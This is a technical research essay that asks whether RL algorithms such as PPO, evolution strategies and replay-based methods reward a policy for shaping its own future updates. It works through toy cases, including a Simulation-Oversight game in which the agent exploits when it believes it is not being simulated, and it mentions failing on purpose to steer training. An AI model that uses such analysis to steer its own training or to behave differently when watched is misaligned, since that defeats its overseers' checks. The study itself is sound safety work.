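Qiu and colleagues' version of evolution strategies does not reward self-influence, though the increased cooperation with large populations in Krueger and colleagues' game might suggest that it would. It scores each perturbed model on its current responses, with no learning between adding the noise and scoring, so the model has no update of its own to influence before it receives its score. Evolution strategies would reward influence on an update if each perturbed model trained for a while before being scored. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware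 policy gradients* discusses an example from multi-agent research, an earlier algorithm called Shaper, which uses evolution strategies to train a policy that shapes how other players learn.

Evolution strategies can reward a relation between separate outputs, even when no learning happens between them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train a model on the relation between its direct answer to a question and its answer to a separate "meta" question. Ordinary gradient descent on individual examples treats the two questions as unrelated inputs. The supervisor in Simulation-Oversight likewise made reward in Real depend on behaviour in Sim, and evolution strategies found a solution that the other algorithms missed. However, a policy gradient can also credit both answers if the code puts them in one episode with a shared reward.

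### Developers as an outer loop

Developers also try several settings, repeat runs with the same settings, and compare checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), then keep whichever performs best. For instance, Qiu and colleagues tried a small grid of settings for each model in their reinforcement-learning baselines and kept the best-performing one. Because developers score models after many updates, a run in which early behaviour led to better learning has an advantage. This selection could reward self-influence even if the training algorithm within each run does not.

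The main objection is that developers compare very few candidates. Choosing the best of *n* independent runs can make a trait at most *n* times as common among the chosen models as among all runs. If 1% of runs produce a policy that usefully shapes its own updates, and developers always choose such a policy when there is one, the best of eight runs will have the trait about 7.7% of the time, while the best of 1,000 would almost certainly have it.

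PBT in Krueger and colleagues' game could compare 1,000 learners after every step. Full training runs are too expensive for comparisons on that scale. Lin and colleagues estimated that testing 25,600 proposals by training a model with just 486 million parameters for each would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

A defender of the view can reply that selection needs no gradient. If the runs differ in how they influence their updates, and this affects their final scores, choosing the best run rewards the influence that raised its score. Selection can reward self-influence this way, but the limit of *n* still applies to how strongly one choice can do so. The scores of a few runs may also differ mostly because of luck or learning rates.

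The effect of selection also depends on what developers copy. If they copy a checkpoint, as PBT does, they keep its parameters. But the inner loop may already have trained away the tendency that helped earlier, as REINFORCE does when it makes the delivery robot less likely to take the new route after its first trip. If developers copy only a learning rate and retrain from scratch, they keep none of the parameters and can affect the policy's behaviour only indirectly.

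Repeated selection could have a larger effect. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model, keeps the best, and trains the next set starting from that version's parameters. A tendency that improves later learning could then become more common with each round, provided the updates between selections don't remove it. This is population-based training with a small population and a long interval, the conditions under which Krueger and colleagues saw the least cooperation.

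## Whether a learned critic carries credit past an update

PPO's critic might reward influence on updates from within the learning algorithm, whereas an outer loop does so from outside it. If the critic's predictions extend beyond the next update, an action could get credit for reward that a later version of the policy will earn.

### How PPO computes an update

PPO alternates between collecting data and training on it (Schulman et al., *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). The current policy first runs for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once. The record of those steps, called a *rollout*, can be much shorter than an episode, so it may stop in the middle of one.

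The code then calculates a *temporal-difference error* for each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here *V* is the critic's estimate. The error is positive if the reward plus the estimate for the next state exceeds the estimate for the current state.

*Generalised advantage estimation* combines these errors into a score for each action:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

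The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the score relies on the critic. At λ = 0 only the first error counts, so the score uses one observed reward and the critic's estimate of everything after it. At λ = 1 the estimates for the states in between cancel, so the score is the sum of observed rewards minus *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>), plus the critic's estimate for the last state if the rollout stopped early.

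Suppose an episode has three steps with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the critic's estimates for the three states are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, and γ is 1. The temporal-difference errors are −0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. The first action's advantage estimate is −0.3 at λ = 0 and +0.5 at λ = 1, so training on the same episode makes the action less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. The difference comes from the critic's low estimate for the second state.

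Finally, PPO adjusts the policy to increase

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where ρ is the importance ratio between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and a positive score gets no further push once its probability passes 0.6. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the change.

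PPO makes several passes over one rollout before collecting the next, and each pass updates the policy slightly on its own data. But the code calculates the scores once, before the first pass, so no action gets credit for how one pass changes the next.

### The critic as baseline and as bootstrap

The critic appears twice in the temporal-difference error. The term −*V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) is a baseline, so on average it adds nothing to the update, even if the critic is badly wrong or predicts reward from after the next update. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) proved this in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* for any baseline that depends only on what happened before the action.

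The proof would fail if the baseline depended on the action being evaluated, so the 2015 algorithm updates the policy with the old critic before fitting the critic to the new data. If it fitted the critic first and the fit were perfect, every temporal-difference error would be zero and the update would leave the policy unchanged.

The other term, γ*V*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>), is a bootstrap that depends on where the action led, so it can favour one action over another. With λ = 1 and complete trajectories, the estimate of the discounted gradient is unbiased however inaccurate the critic is. Lowering λ reduces noise but introduces bias wherever the critic is wrong. The researchers got their best results with λ between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a walking biped, so some reliance on the bootstrap seems to help despite the bias.

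### A flag that outlasts the update

Suppose each rollout lasts one step, and the policy updates after every rollout. On the first step, the policy can do nothing or press a switch, which sets a flag and lowers its reward by 0.1. The environment does not reset, so the flag stays set through the update. On the second step, the updated policy receives a reward of 1 if the flag is set and 0 otherwise, and then the episode ends.

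The first rollout stops before the second reward arrives, so the critic's estimate replaces it. With a discount of 0.9 and a critic that has learned that the flag is worth 1, pressing the switch scores −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, and doing nothing scores 0. Training favours pressing the switch because of a reward that only a later version of the policy will earn.

The critic learns its estimate from earlier occasions when the flag was set. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each reward the critic observes. The first press scores −0.1. After one flagged step the estimate is 0.1 and a press scores −0.01, and after two it is 0.19 and a press scores +0.071. So the first few presses have to happen by chance, while training slightly discourages them, whereas Carlsmith's far-sighted supervisor would have rewarded the first one.

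Small changes to the set-up remove the credit:

| Set-up | Score for pressing | Score for doing nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag lasts and is part of the critic's input | −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Environment clears the flag before the second step | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Flag lasts but is missing from the critic's input | −0.1 + 0.9*v* | 0.9*v* | −0.1 |
| Code treats the cut-off as an ending | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

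In the third row, *v* is the average reward on the second step. Pressing the switch still increases total reward in this case, but training discourages it because the critic gives both actions the same estimate.

The cross-update term multiplies the second return, *R*₂, by the gradient for the first episode's actions. Bootstrapping replaces *R*₂ with *V*(*s*<sub>T</sub>), the critic's estimate for the last state. But the expected value of *R*₂ depends on both the last state and the updated parameters θ′. An ordinary critic takes only the state as input, so at best it learns an average over the parameters that training has produced. An action can therefore earn credit through the critic if it changes the state, but not if its only lasting effect is on θ′.

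The delivery robot's practice leaves this kind of trace. If the robot starts each morning at the same depot, the critic's estimate for the depot is the same whichever route the robot took the day before, and the new route still loses 2 points.

Suppose the critic's input also includes a logbook that records yesterday's route, and the skill fades after a day without practice. The critic can learn that 7 points follow a day on the new route and 3 follow a day on the old one. Counting one further day, the new route scores 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 and the old route scores 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, so training favours practice. But if the skill doesn't fade, a robot that has practised once can earn 7 whatever the logbook records, and the critic soon predicts the same reward for both entries. The critic learns from repetition, so it is poorly suited to crediting a one-time improvement.

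In *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) trained critics that take the policy's parameters as an input and can estimate how well a policy they have never encountered would perform. Such a critic could in principle tell a practised robot from an unpractised one. But to credit yesterday's route, the code would have to evaluate the parameters that the update produces, which don't exist yet when PPO calculates its scores.

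Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, built a critic whose predictions span many updates. Their *lifetime value function* takes as input everything that has happened since a policy began training and predicts all the reward the policy has yet to earn. That history includes the data behind every update, so it carries information about what the policy has learned. They used this critic to train a reward function, then used that reward function to train new policies from scratch.

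In one test, two objects swapped rewards every 250 episodes. The learned reward function began to penalise the better object a few episodes before each swap, which made the policy less committed to that object and quicker to adapt afterwards. The reward function had learned to shape the policy's updates in a way that increased later reward. This required a special-purpose critic and gradients calculated through a series of updates, neither of which PPO has. On three of the four tasks, training the reward function to maximise the return of a single episode instead of the whole lifetime gave worse results.

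### Cut-offs and endings

The table's last row depends on a programming decision. *Termination* is when the task itself ends, for instance because a robot falls over. *Truncation* is when the experimenter stops a run that could have continued. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) called treating truncation as termination a common mistake. Their remedy, *partial-episode bootstrapping*, adds the estimate γ*V*(*s*′) at a truncation but not at a termination.

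They trained a simulated hopping robot with PPO on runs of only 200 steps. With the remedy, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. In another experiment, the time limit counted as a real ending and the policy's input included the time remaining. That robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, because the fall that followed did not reduce its reward.

In another of their examples, the best action on the last step depends on how the code treats the time limit. A policy can wait for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives −1 on every later step. If the code treats the limit as the end of the episode, jumping on the last step is worth 1. If it bootstraps with a discount of 0.9, an accurate critic values the trap at −10, so the jump is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.

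Partial-episode bootstrapping still resets the environment after each cut-off, so the reward that the critic predicts for the last state never arrives in that run. The critic learns its estimate from other runs that reached a similar state earlier. The one-step flag example has no such runs, because every rollout would start with the flag unset. In longer runs, a flag set early brings reward before the limit, and the critic's estimate then gives the same credit to flags set on the last step. The policy gets credit for a continuation that doesn't happen, and its actions don't affect the rewards that later versions of it receive.

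Bootstrapping can also credit an action with reward that the agent cannot reach. Pardo and colleagues gave a Q-learning agent three moves to reach one of two goals, with a penalty of 1 per move and no information about the time left. The agent headed for the nearest goal even when that goal was too far away to reach. They note that Monte Carlo methods such as REINFORCE avoid this error because they use complete returns.

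PPO can credit an action with reward that arrives after an update only if the run continues. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu tested this kind of training on simulated robots in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025). They removed the time limits and treated a reset after a fall as an ordinary step with a penalty of 10, so that reward after the reset still mattered. For comparison, they trained other policies to maximise reward only up to the reset.

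The policies that trained past resets usually fell more often and earned more reward. On the humanoid task, PPO's policy needed about 172 resets in 10,000 steps and earned 7.65 per step, compared with 66 resets and 5.30 per step for the policy that trained only up to the reset. PPO's average reward was higher in three of the five tasks. So the critic carried credit over a boundary that would normally end an episode. In PPO, some of the reward beyond a reset comes after an update. But Wan and colleagues varied the resets but not the updates, so we can't tell how much of the difference depends on credit crossing an update.

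The discount factor limits how much credit a learned critic could carry past an update. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. In a rollout of 1,000 steps, only the actions near the end get much credit for anything after the update. Raising γ to 0.999 would extend the range, but when Wan and colleagues did this, PPO did worse in 13 of 15 tasks. PPO also learned poorly in several of the tasks that had no resets.

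### The lagging critic

A critic can also fall behind the policy it evaluates. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023) argues that this lets a policy collect reinforcement for the same behaviour without limit. In its example, a language model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The critic's estimate starts at 0 and jumps to the most recent reward.

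Choosing "wedding" first scores 1 and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.73. Choosing "party" next scores −0.5, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 0.82. The estimate then drops to 0.5, so the next "wedding" scores +0.5 even though it isn't new, and its probability rises to 0.88. The cycle can repeat until the model almost never writes "party".

TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn proposed subtracting the critic's estimate for the chosen action instead of its estimate for the state. The score falls to zero once the critic predicts the reward correctly, and the model keeps some probability on both words. One commenter blamed the critic's learning rate, because an estimate that always moves by a fixed fraction never settles. The commenter also said that the oscillation doesn't cause the collapse. TurnTrout answered that the modified rule converges even with a fixed learning rate.

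The commenter is right that the collapse does not need the oscillation. Let *p* be the probability of "wedding", set by one parameter as in the inverted bandit, and let *b* be the critic's estimate before the choice. The average policy-gradient update is

$$p(1-p)\big[(1-b) - (0.5-b)\big] = 0.5\,p(1-p)$$

The critic's estimate cancels out of the expected update. Training with a perfectly accurate critic would push *p* towards 1, just as it does with a lagging one, because "wedding" gets a higher reward. In a one-step problem like this, the lag only adds noise.

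It doesn't reward the model for shaping its updates either. To do that, it would have to credit "party" for lowering the critic's estimate and so enlarging the next update in favour of "wedding". But the rewards PPO adds up don't include the size of a later update.

A lagging critic does more harm when PPO bootstraps from it. Suppose the critic values a state at 1 when the true value is 0, and corrects a tenth of the error on each visit. The action that leads to that state gets undeserved credit in proportion to 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, which adds up to 10 over all visits. This bias disappears as the critic improves, whereas the credit for pressing the switch is largest when the critic is accurate. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, bootstrapping in the switch case reveals an incentive that a one-step return would hide.

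*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also reports an experiment in which a small transformer played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, as in Krueger and colleagues' game, but with the history of moves in its input. Cooperating after a defection earned −1.76, compared with −0.74 for defecting again, but it set up a defection worth 2 on the next move. PPO quickly learned to alternate between the two, which was the best strategy. This shows that PPO can reinforce a move that lowers the immediate reward if it leads to a larger reward later through the visible history. However, the moves belong to a single sequence, so the result doesn't show that PPO assigns credit across an update.

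### Where PPO falls

PPO behaves like REINFORCE with Monte Carlo returns only if λ is 1 and the episodes are complete. Even at λ = 1, the 2017 estimator for fixed-length rollouts adds the critic's estimate for the last state.

| How PPO runs | What fills in for unobserved reward | Credit past an update |
|---|---|---|
| Complete episodes, λ = 1 | nothing | none |
| Complete episodes, λ below 1 | estimates that stop at the episode's end | none, but critic errors bias the gradient |
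| Cut-off treated as an ending | nothing after the cut-off | none |
| Cut-off bootstrapped, then a reset | an estimate for a continuation that never happens | none for reward actually earned later |
| Cut-off bootstrapped, environment continues | an estimate learned partly from later policies' rewards | yes, for lasting effects in the critic's input |

In the last case, PPO has a state incentive that extends across updates. It still has no policy incentive, because the critic's estimate does not reflect how changing the starting parameters would change the parameters after the update.

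More precise credit assignment would not change the classification. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) modified PPO to divide a trajectory's reward among the actions that caused it, so lucky actions get less credit than skilful ones. They proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it cannot add a reward for influence that the original return lacked.

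PPO for language models usually belongs in the first two rows, since each response is an episode and ends before the update. Long responses can be an exception. Lambert's sample code treats a truncated response as finished if the training penalises truncation. *PAEC* (2026) reports that a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of responses early in training, and that this may have favoured shorter ones, since the training scored final answers and a response without one can't reliably earn reward.

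*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) updates the model on responses it has not finished writing. If the updated model then completes the same response, training could credit the earlier words with helping it reach the answer, because the critic's input includes those words. Training would not credit them with improving the model's weights.

The algorithm's name is often not enough to tell which row applies. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved simulated walking, and listed it among choices researchers often overlook or leave undocumented.

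## Whether replayed and outdated data change the result

PPO discards each rollout after a few passes, so its data never get very old. Algorithms with a replay buffer keep training on past experience long after the policy has changed. Each action therefore affects more of the later updates, because the algorithm reuses the record of it. A single update also draws on data from many versions of the policy, and this mix can change which actions look good.

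### Longer influence without extra credit

DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that learned to play Atari games, shows how long the influence can last. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes DQN's buffer, which holds the last million transitions, each made up of one step's state, action, reward and next state. For every four new transitions, the algorithm makes one update on 32 drawn at random from the buffer, so it uses each transition about eight times. A transition stays available for 250,000 updates.

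Reusing data in these ways doesn't give the action credit for improving the policy. Each time the delivery robot trains on the data from its first trip on the new route, it learns more about the junctions, but the same 1-point shortfall counts against the route again.

Replay can, however, credit an action for an effect whose value the algorithm learned only later. In the earlier switch example, the first press scored −0.1 because the critic had not yet learned that the flag was valuable. PPO would have trained on that score and discarded the data. Q-learning recalculates its target each time it reuses the data, so the same press scores 0.8 once the critic has learned that the flag is worth 1. As with PPO, an action gets credit only for effects that appear in the critic's input.

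### Pooling data from different policies

Mixing data from different policies can also reverse which action an algorithm prefers. This happens in Krueger and colleagues' game against one's past self, where cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next one by a point. The calculations here follow from the game's rewards and are not in their paper.

Suppose a buffer holds equal amounts of data from two policies, one that cooperates 95% of the time and one that cooperates 5% of the time. Most of the cooperation in the buffer comes from the first policy, which usually also cooperated the time before. The previous action was therefore cooperation in 90.5% of the cases where the current action is cooperation, but in only 9.5% of the cases where it is defection.

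Cooperating earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, so its average in the buffer is −0.095. Defecting earns 1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection, and its average is −0.405. Cooperation's average is therefore 0.31 points higher than defection's in the pooled data, although it is 0.5 points lower within each policy's own data.

Whether an importance ratio removes this reversal depends on the probability in its denominator. Suppose a single parameter sets the policy's probability of cooperating, as in the inverted bandit, and the current policy cooperates half the time. The table gives the average policy-gradient update, with positive numbers favouring cooperation.

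| Weight on each stored sample | Average update |
|---|---|
| None | +0.078 |
| Current probability ÷ pooled probability | +0.078 |
| Current probability ÷ the sample's own recorded probability | −0.125 |
| The same, but capped at 2 | +0.015 |

The pooled probability of each action is 0.5, the same as the current policy's, so every ratio in the second row is 1 and nothing changes. Dividing instead by the probability that the acting policy gave the action works because the two policies then count equally for each action. For instance, the cooperative policy's rare defections get a weight of 10. Most of the correction comes from these large weights, so the reversal returns if the code caps them below about 2.9.

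Storing the right probability is easy. *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (2021) analyses a generic algorithm whose buffer stores each transition with its likelihood. But pooled probabilities can be a reasonable choice because they avoid extreme ratios. *Variance Reduction based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Xie and Feng, 2022) builds a replay method on multiple importance sampling, a family of techniques for combining samples from several sources. Dividing by the pooled probability is a standard technique in that family. It causes no bias when every policy acts from the same starting conditions, but in this game each policy creates its own, and the agent can't see them.

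The reversal also requires very different policies. If *m* is the average cooperation rate in the buffer and *V* is the variance of the rate between policies, the pooled difference between cooperating and defecting is

$$-0.5 + \frac{V}{m(1-m)}$$

The fraction is 0.81 for policies at 95% and 5%, but 0.04 for policies at 60% and 40%, which leaves cooperation 0.46 points behind defection. With *m* at one half, the two policies have to be further apart than about 85% and 15% before cooperation looks better. The effect can also disappear during training, because as the policy learns to cooperate, the buffer fills with similar data, *V* shrinks, and defection looks better again.

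Pooling favours whatever actions coincided with good conditions in the past, whether or not they caused them, so this result should not be read as planning over updates. Suppose actions had no effect on later rewards, but the first policy happened to run in summer, when every action earned an extra point. Pooled averages would again favour cooperation, because most of the cooperation took place in summer. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agent pooled data in this way without a buffer.

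Researchers in multi-agent learning had already met a version of this problem, because stored data describe teammates and opponents who have since changed. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) tested two remedies in small StarCraft battles. The first weighted each sample by how likely the other players' recorded actions were under their current policies, with the weights capped at 2, and helped only slightly. The second gave the network a "fingerprint" of the data's age, consisting of the training iteration and the rate of random exploration, and greatly improved networks without memory.

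Either remedy would work in the game against one's past self if we treat the past self as the other player. A fingerprint that separates the two policies would let the learner compare actions within each policy's data, where defection is always 0.5 points better. In StarCraft, networks with memory depended less on these remedies. They could partly infer an episode's age from how random the players' moves looked. Foerster and colleagues recovered the exploration rate from the networks' internal state with a simple linear model.

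### Learning to curate a buffer

A policy would shape its own updates in a stronger sense if it chose actions for what they add to the replay buffer. Training can reward this only if returns include rewards from after the next update, because a useful record helps only once the algorithm has trained on it. The policy's input must also contain some information about the buffer. Otherwise, the policy can learn only a fixed habit and can't adapt its actions to what the buffer is missing.

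Suppose the buffer keeps the last ten days of data, and the delivery robot can handle a rare junction only while the buffer contains an example of it. The robot loses 2 points for visiting the junction and 1 point for each day without the skill. A robot whose input includes the age of its last example can learn to visit once every ten days, for an average loss of 0.2 points a day. A robot without that input has to visit at random, and its best option is to visit on about 16% of days, for an average loss of about 0.5 points a day. With one-day returns, neither robot learns to visit, because the return includes only the 2-point loss from the visit.

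Ordinary replay algorithms provide neither condition. *Experience Replay Optimization* (Zha, Lai and colleagues, 2019) provides both, but for a program separate from the agent. This program, the "replay policy", chooses which stored transitions the agent trains on, using each transition's reward, time step and temporal-difference error. The replay policy is trained with REINFORCE, and its reward is the agent's return after training minus the agent's return before.

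The replay policy therefore gets credit across an update, which required the researchers to build a second learner. The agent that acts in the environment gets no such credit. If it produces a useful transition, the replay policy earns the reward for picking it. The method learned faster than uniform sampling on most of the eight simulated control tasks.

### Prioritised replay

Prioritised replay ties an action's influence to its result. Schaul and colleagues replay a transition more often when its temporal-difference error is large, meaning that the outcome surprised the critic. They draw transition *i* with probability

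$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^\alpha}{\sum_k p_k^\alpha}$$

where *p* is the size of the error, plus a small constant in one version, and α sets how strongly it counts. New transitions start with the highest priority so that the algorithm uses each at least once. On 49 Atari games, this raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% of human performance.

In prioritized replay, a transition's priority determines how often the code reuses it, and the sign of the error determines whether each reuse raises or lowers the action's estimated value. A surprising result gets a higher priority, so the action has more influence on later updates, but training doesn't reward the surprise. If the result is surprisingly bad, the code lowers the action's value more often.

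Schaul and colleagues also shrink the step for transitions that they replay more often, using a weight that grows stronger during training. With their setting of α = 0.6, they replay a transition with an error of 1 about four times as often as one with an error of 0.1. The weight reduces the effect of this extra replay to a factor of about 2.3 at the start of training and cancels it by the end.

Without that correction, the choice of priority can change what training favours. One variant they discuss gives positive surprises more priority than negative ones. Suppose an action earns 3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1, and the code replays the good outcomes twice as often. The action then appears to average 1.67, and training will favour it over one that reliably earns 1.5. This favours risky actions, but it still gives no credit for improving the policy. Their preliminary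 experiments with such variants were inconclusive.

Schaul and colleagues suggested, but did not test, an extension that would credit exploration settings for their effect on updates. The number of times the algorithm replays a transition roughly indicates how useful it was, so they proposed feeding this number back to the part of the system that controls exploration. The system would choose exploration settings for each episode, count how often the resulting transitions were later replayed, and shift towards settings that produced more useful data.

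### How old the data are in language-model training

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, describes reinforcement learning for language models as almost entirely on-policy. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, call asynchronous training the standard way to scale it. Both descriptions are fair because most asynchronous systems train on data that is only slightly out of date.

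Developers use asynchronous training for speed. If a system generates a whole batch of responses before training on it, most of its machines sit idle until the longest response is finished. An asynchronous system keeps generating responses while other machines update the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a response in such a system becomes outdated first while the model is writing it and then while it waits to be used for training.

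Some systems send new parameters to the machines generating responses while a response is still in progress. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on Cursor's coding model, describes this as one way to keep data close to the current policy. One version of the model may then write the first half of a response and a newer version the second half, and the final reward counts for both halves.

When a model is updated partway through a response, the final reward also credits the half written before the update, but that half usually did not cause the update. The system trained on other, finished responses, which influenced how the newer version completes this one but get no credit for it. To reward the first half for shaping the update, a system would have to train on that half while the response was unfinished and later credit it with the final reward.

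### Corrections and stability

Developers correct for outdated data mainly with importance ratios, which compare the current probability of a token, or word fragment, with the probability recorded when it was generated. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that labels every token with the version of the model that generated it and excludes tokens whose ratio is too high or too low. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a system that uses a similar rule and also drops very old samples.

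These ratios use the probability recorded with each sample, like the ratios that removed the reversal in the game. Excluding extreme ratios weakens the protection against reversal, as capping did, but the effect is small while the policies stay close together.

Keeping the right probabilities is difficult. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why the ratio may differ from 1. The model may have changed since it wrote the response, or the generation and training software may compute different probabilities for the same model. Separating these effects requires the old model's probabilities as the training software would have computed them, but asynchronous systems have often discarded that model by then. Substituting another version leaves the total ratio correct but makes the limits on each part interfere with each other,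 which is a problem for stability more than for incentives.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the age of the training data affects stability. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They trained two small Llama models on mathematics problems and refreshed the model that generated responses only every 8, 16 or 32 updates. They used GRPO's usual clipped ratios with no further correction.

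Runs stayed stable when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the age of the data therefore roughly halved the highest learning rate at which training stayed stable. Among the runs that collapsed, the age of the data didn't affect how soon they did so. They collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 updates at 10⁻⁷. Some had been improving steadily until they collapsed.

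Song and colleagues explain this with a model in which old data keep pushing the policy in the direction it has already moved. If they are right, a policy's past behaviour can strongly affect its later updates even though training doesn't reward that effect. The effect here is a sharp fall in reward, so it is clearly not a strategy that training taught.

Other experiments tested the effect of reusing responses for longer. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), models trained for 4,096 updates averaged 45.7% on mathematics tests if they used a single set of responses throughout, 48.0% if they generated new responses four times during training, and 47.3% if they did so eight times, so more frequent refreshing did not always raise accuracy. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to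 16. Zhao and colleagues kept training stable on data 50 updates old by correcting the critic as well as the policy, and each step ran 2.46 times faster than in synchronous training.

Prioritised replay has also been used to train language models. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard version made results worse because old, high-priority responses kept dominating training after they stopped being useful. They multiplied each priority by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the response's age. The modified method beat on-policy training, for example by 46% on a search task.

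*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay method that favors responses scoring far above or below their group's average. If one of eight responses is correct, its score is seven times as far from the average as each wrong one's, so the method will reuse it much more often. The method also deletes old responses and includes fresh ones in every batch. It did better than both plain GRPO and simple replay on mathematics tests.

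Another design replays problems instead of responses. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) uses the model's past results on a problem to determine how often that problem comes up again. A model could in principle influence which problems it trains on later by failing on purpose, but under this training a failed answer only loses reward and gets no credit for later rewards.

All of these comparisons measure how fast a system trains, how well the final model scores and whether training collapses. A method can do well on all three whether or not it rewards self-influence.

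### What outdated responses get credit for

Some findings do bear on incentives, because they concern what a stored action gets credit for. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) gives the exact correction for an old response, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. Like the whole-episode ratios in the whisky grid, this product can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Systems therefore often use a separate ratio for each token.

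*COPC* (2026) explains that the ratio adjusts how much a token counts but doesn't correct the token's score, which still depends on how the *old* policy finished the response. For example, an earlier version of a model might have chosen a promising method and then made an arithmetic slip that the current version would avoid. Training on the old response discourages the method, although it would now succeed.

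Outdated data score an action by what an earlier version of the policy did, whereas rewarding the action for improving the policy would require scoring it by what a later version does. The delivery robot's early records still show the new route as worth 1 point after practice has made it worth 7, so ordinary reinforcement takes longer to start favouring it.

Pooling easy and hard problems can also mislead people who study these systems, by making it look as if outdated responses are less accurate because of their age. In the training logs analysed in *DORA* (2026), the model solved 58.9% of problems with up-to-date responses and 55.6% with responses one version old, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems take longer to answer, so their responses are more likely to be out of date by the time they are finished.

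The same kind of mixing could in principle mislead the training algorithm, as it does in the game. But *DORA* uses data at most three versions old, and its model was improving by only about 0.11 percentage points per step. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* could still treat 80% to 95% of tokens as on-policy after up to 16 updates. These policies are much more alike than the 85% and 15% policies that the reversal needs, though a buffer spanning a whole training run might come closer to that gap.

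## Whether function approximation restores the missing incentive

Replay lets one action affect many later updates, each of which can change behaviour in many situations because the weights are shared. If practising at one junction improved the delivery robot's driving at twenty others, the practice would gain it far more points over the following weeks. But REINFORCE with one-day episodes would still count only the points the robot lost on the day it practised.

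Sharing weights should arguably help restore the missing incentive, because when the same weights control behaviour in two places, a reward earned in one also reinforces behaviour in the other. In Simulation-Oversight, REINFORCE did not account for how the policy's behaviour in simulation affected its reward in reality, so a version with shared weights is a good test of this argument.

### A supervisor who simulates a policy with shared weights

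Suppose the agent can't tell Sim from Real, and a single parameter sets its probability *x* of choosing Exploit in both. Langlois and Everitt did not study this variant, so the results here are derived from their rewards. In Real, Complete earns 2, Exploit earns 3 and Abort earns −3. As before, assume the agent never intends to Abort and that the code credits intended actions.

With probability *x*, the supervisor's simulated check produces Exploit, and the agent gets −3. Otherwise the agent acts freely and earns 2 + *x* on average. The expected reward, given Real, is therefore

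$$-3x + (1-x)(2+x) = 2 - 4x - x^2$$

The derivative is −4 − 2*x*, which is always negative, so the agent would earn more by exploiting less.

REINFORCE compares the rewards that follow each intended action. The supervisor's sample is drawn separately from the intended action, so it blocks Exploit and Complete with the same probability, *x*. When the action goes through, Exploit earns 1 point more than Complete. Its expected reward is therefore higher by 1 − *x*, so the update favours Exploit.

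The missing part is the effect of being simulated, which is −(5 + *x*) because the average reward falls from 2 + *x* to −3 if the simulated action is Exploit instead of Complete.

Sharing parameters makes the problem worse. Suppose 90% of episodes reach Real and the other 10% reach Sim, where Exploit earns 1 point more than Complete. With separate parameters, only visits to Sim train the behaviour there, and the push towards exploiting is 0.1. With a shared parameter, the push is 1 − 0.9*x*, or 0.55 when *x* is one half, because rewards for exploiting in Real also train the behaviour that the supervisor checks. The full derivative at that point is −4.4.

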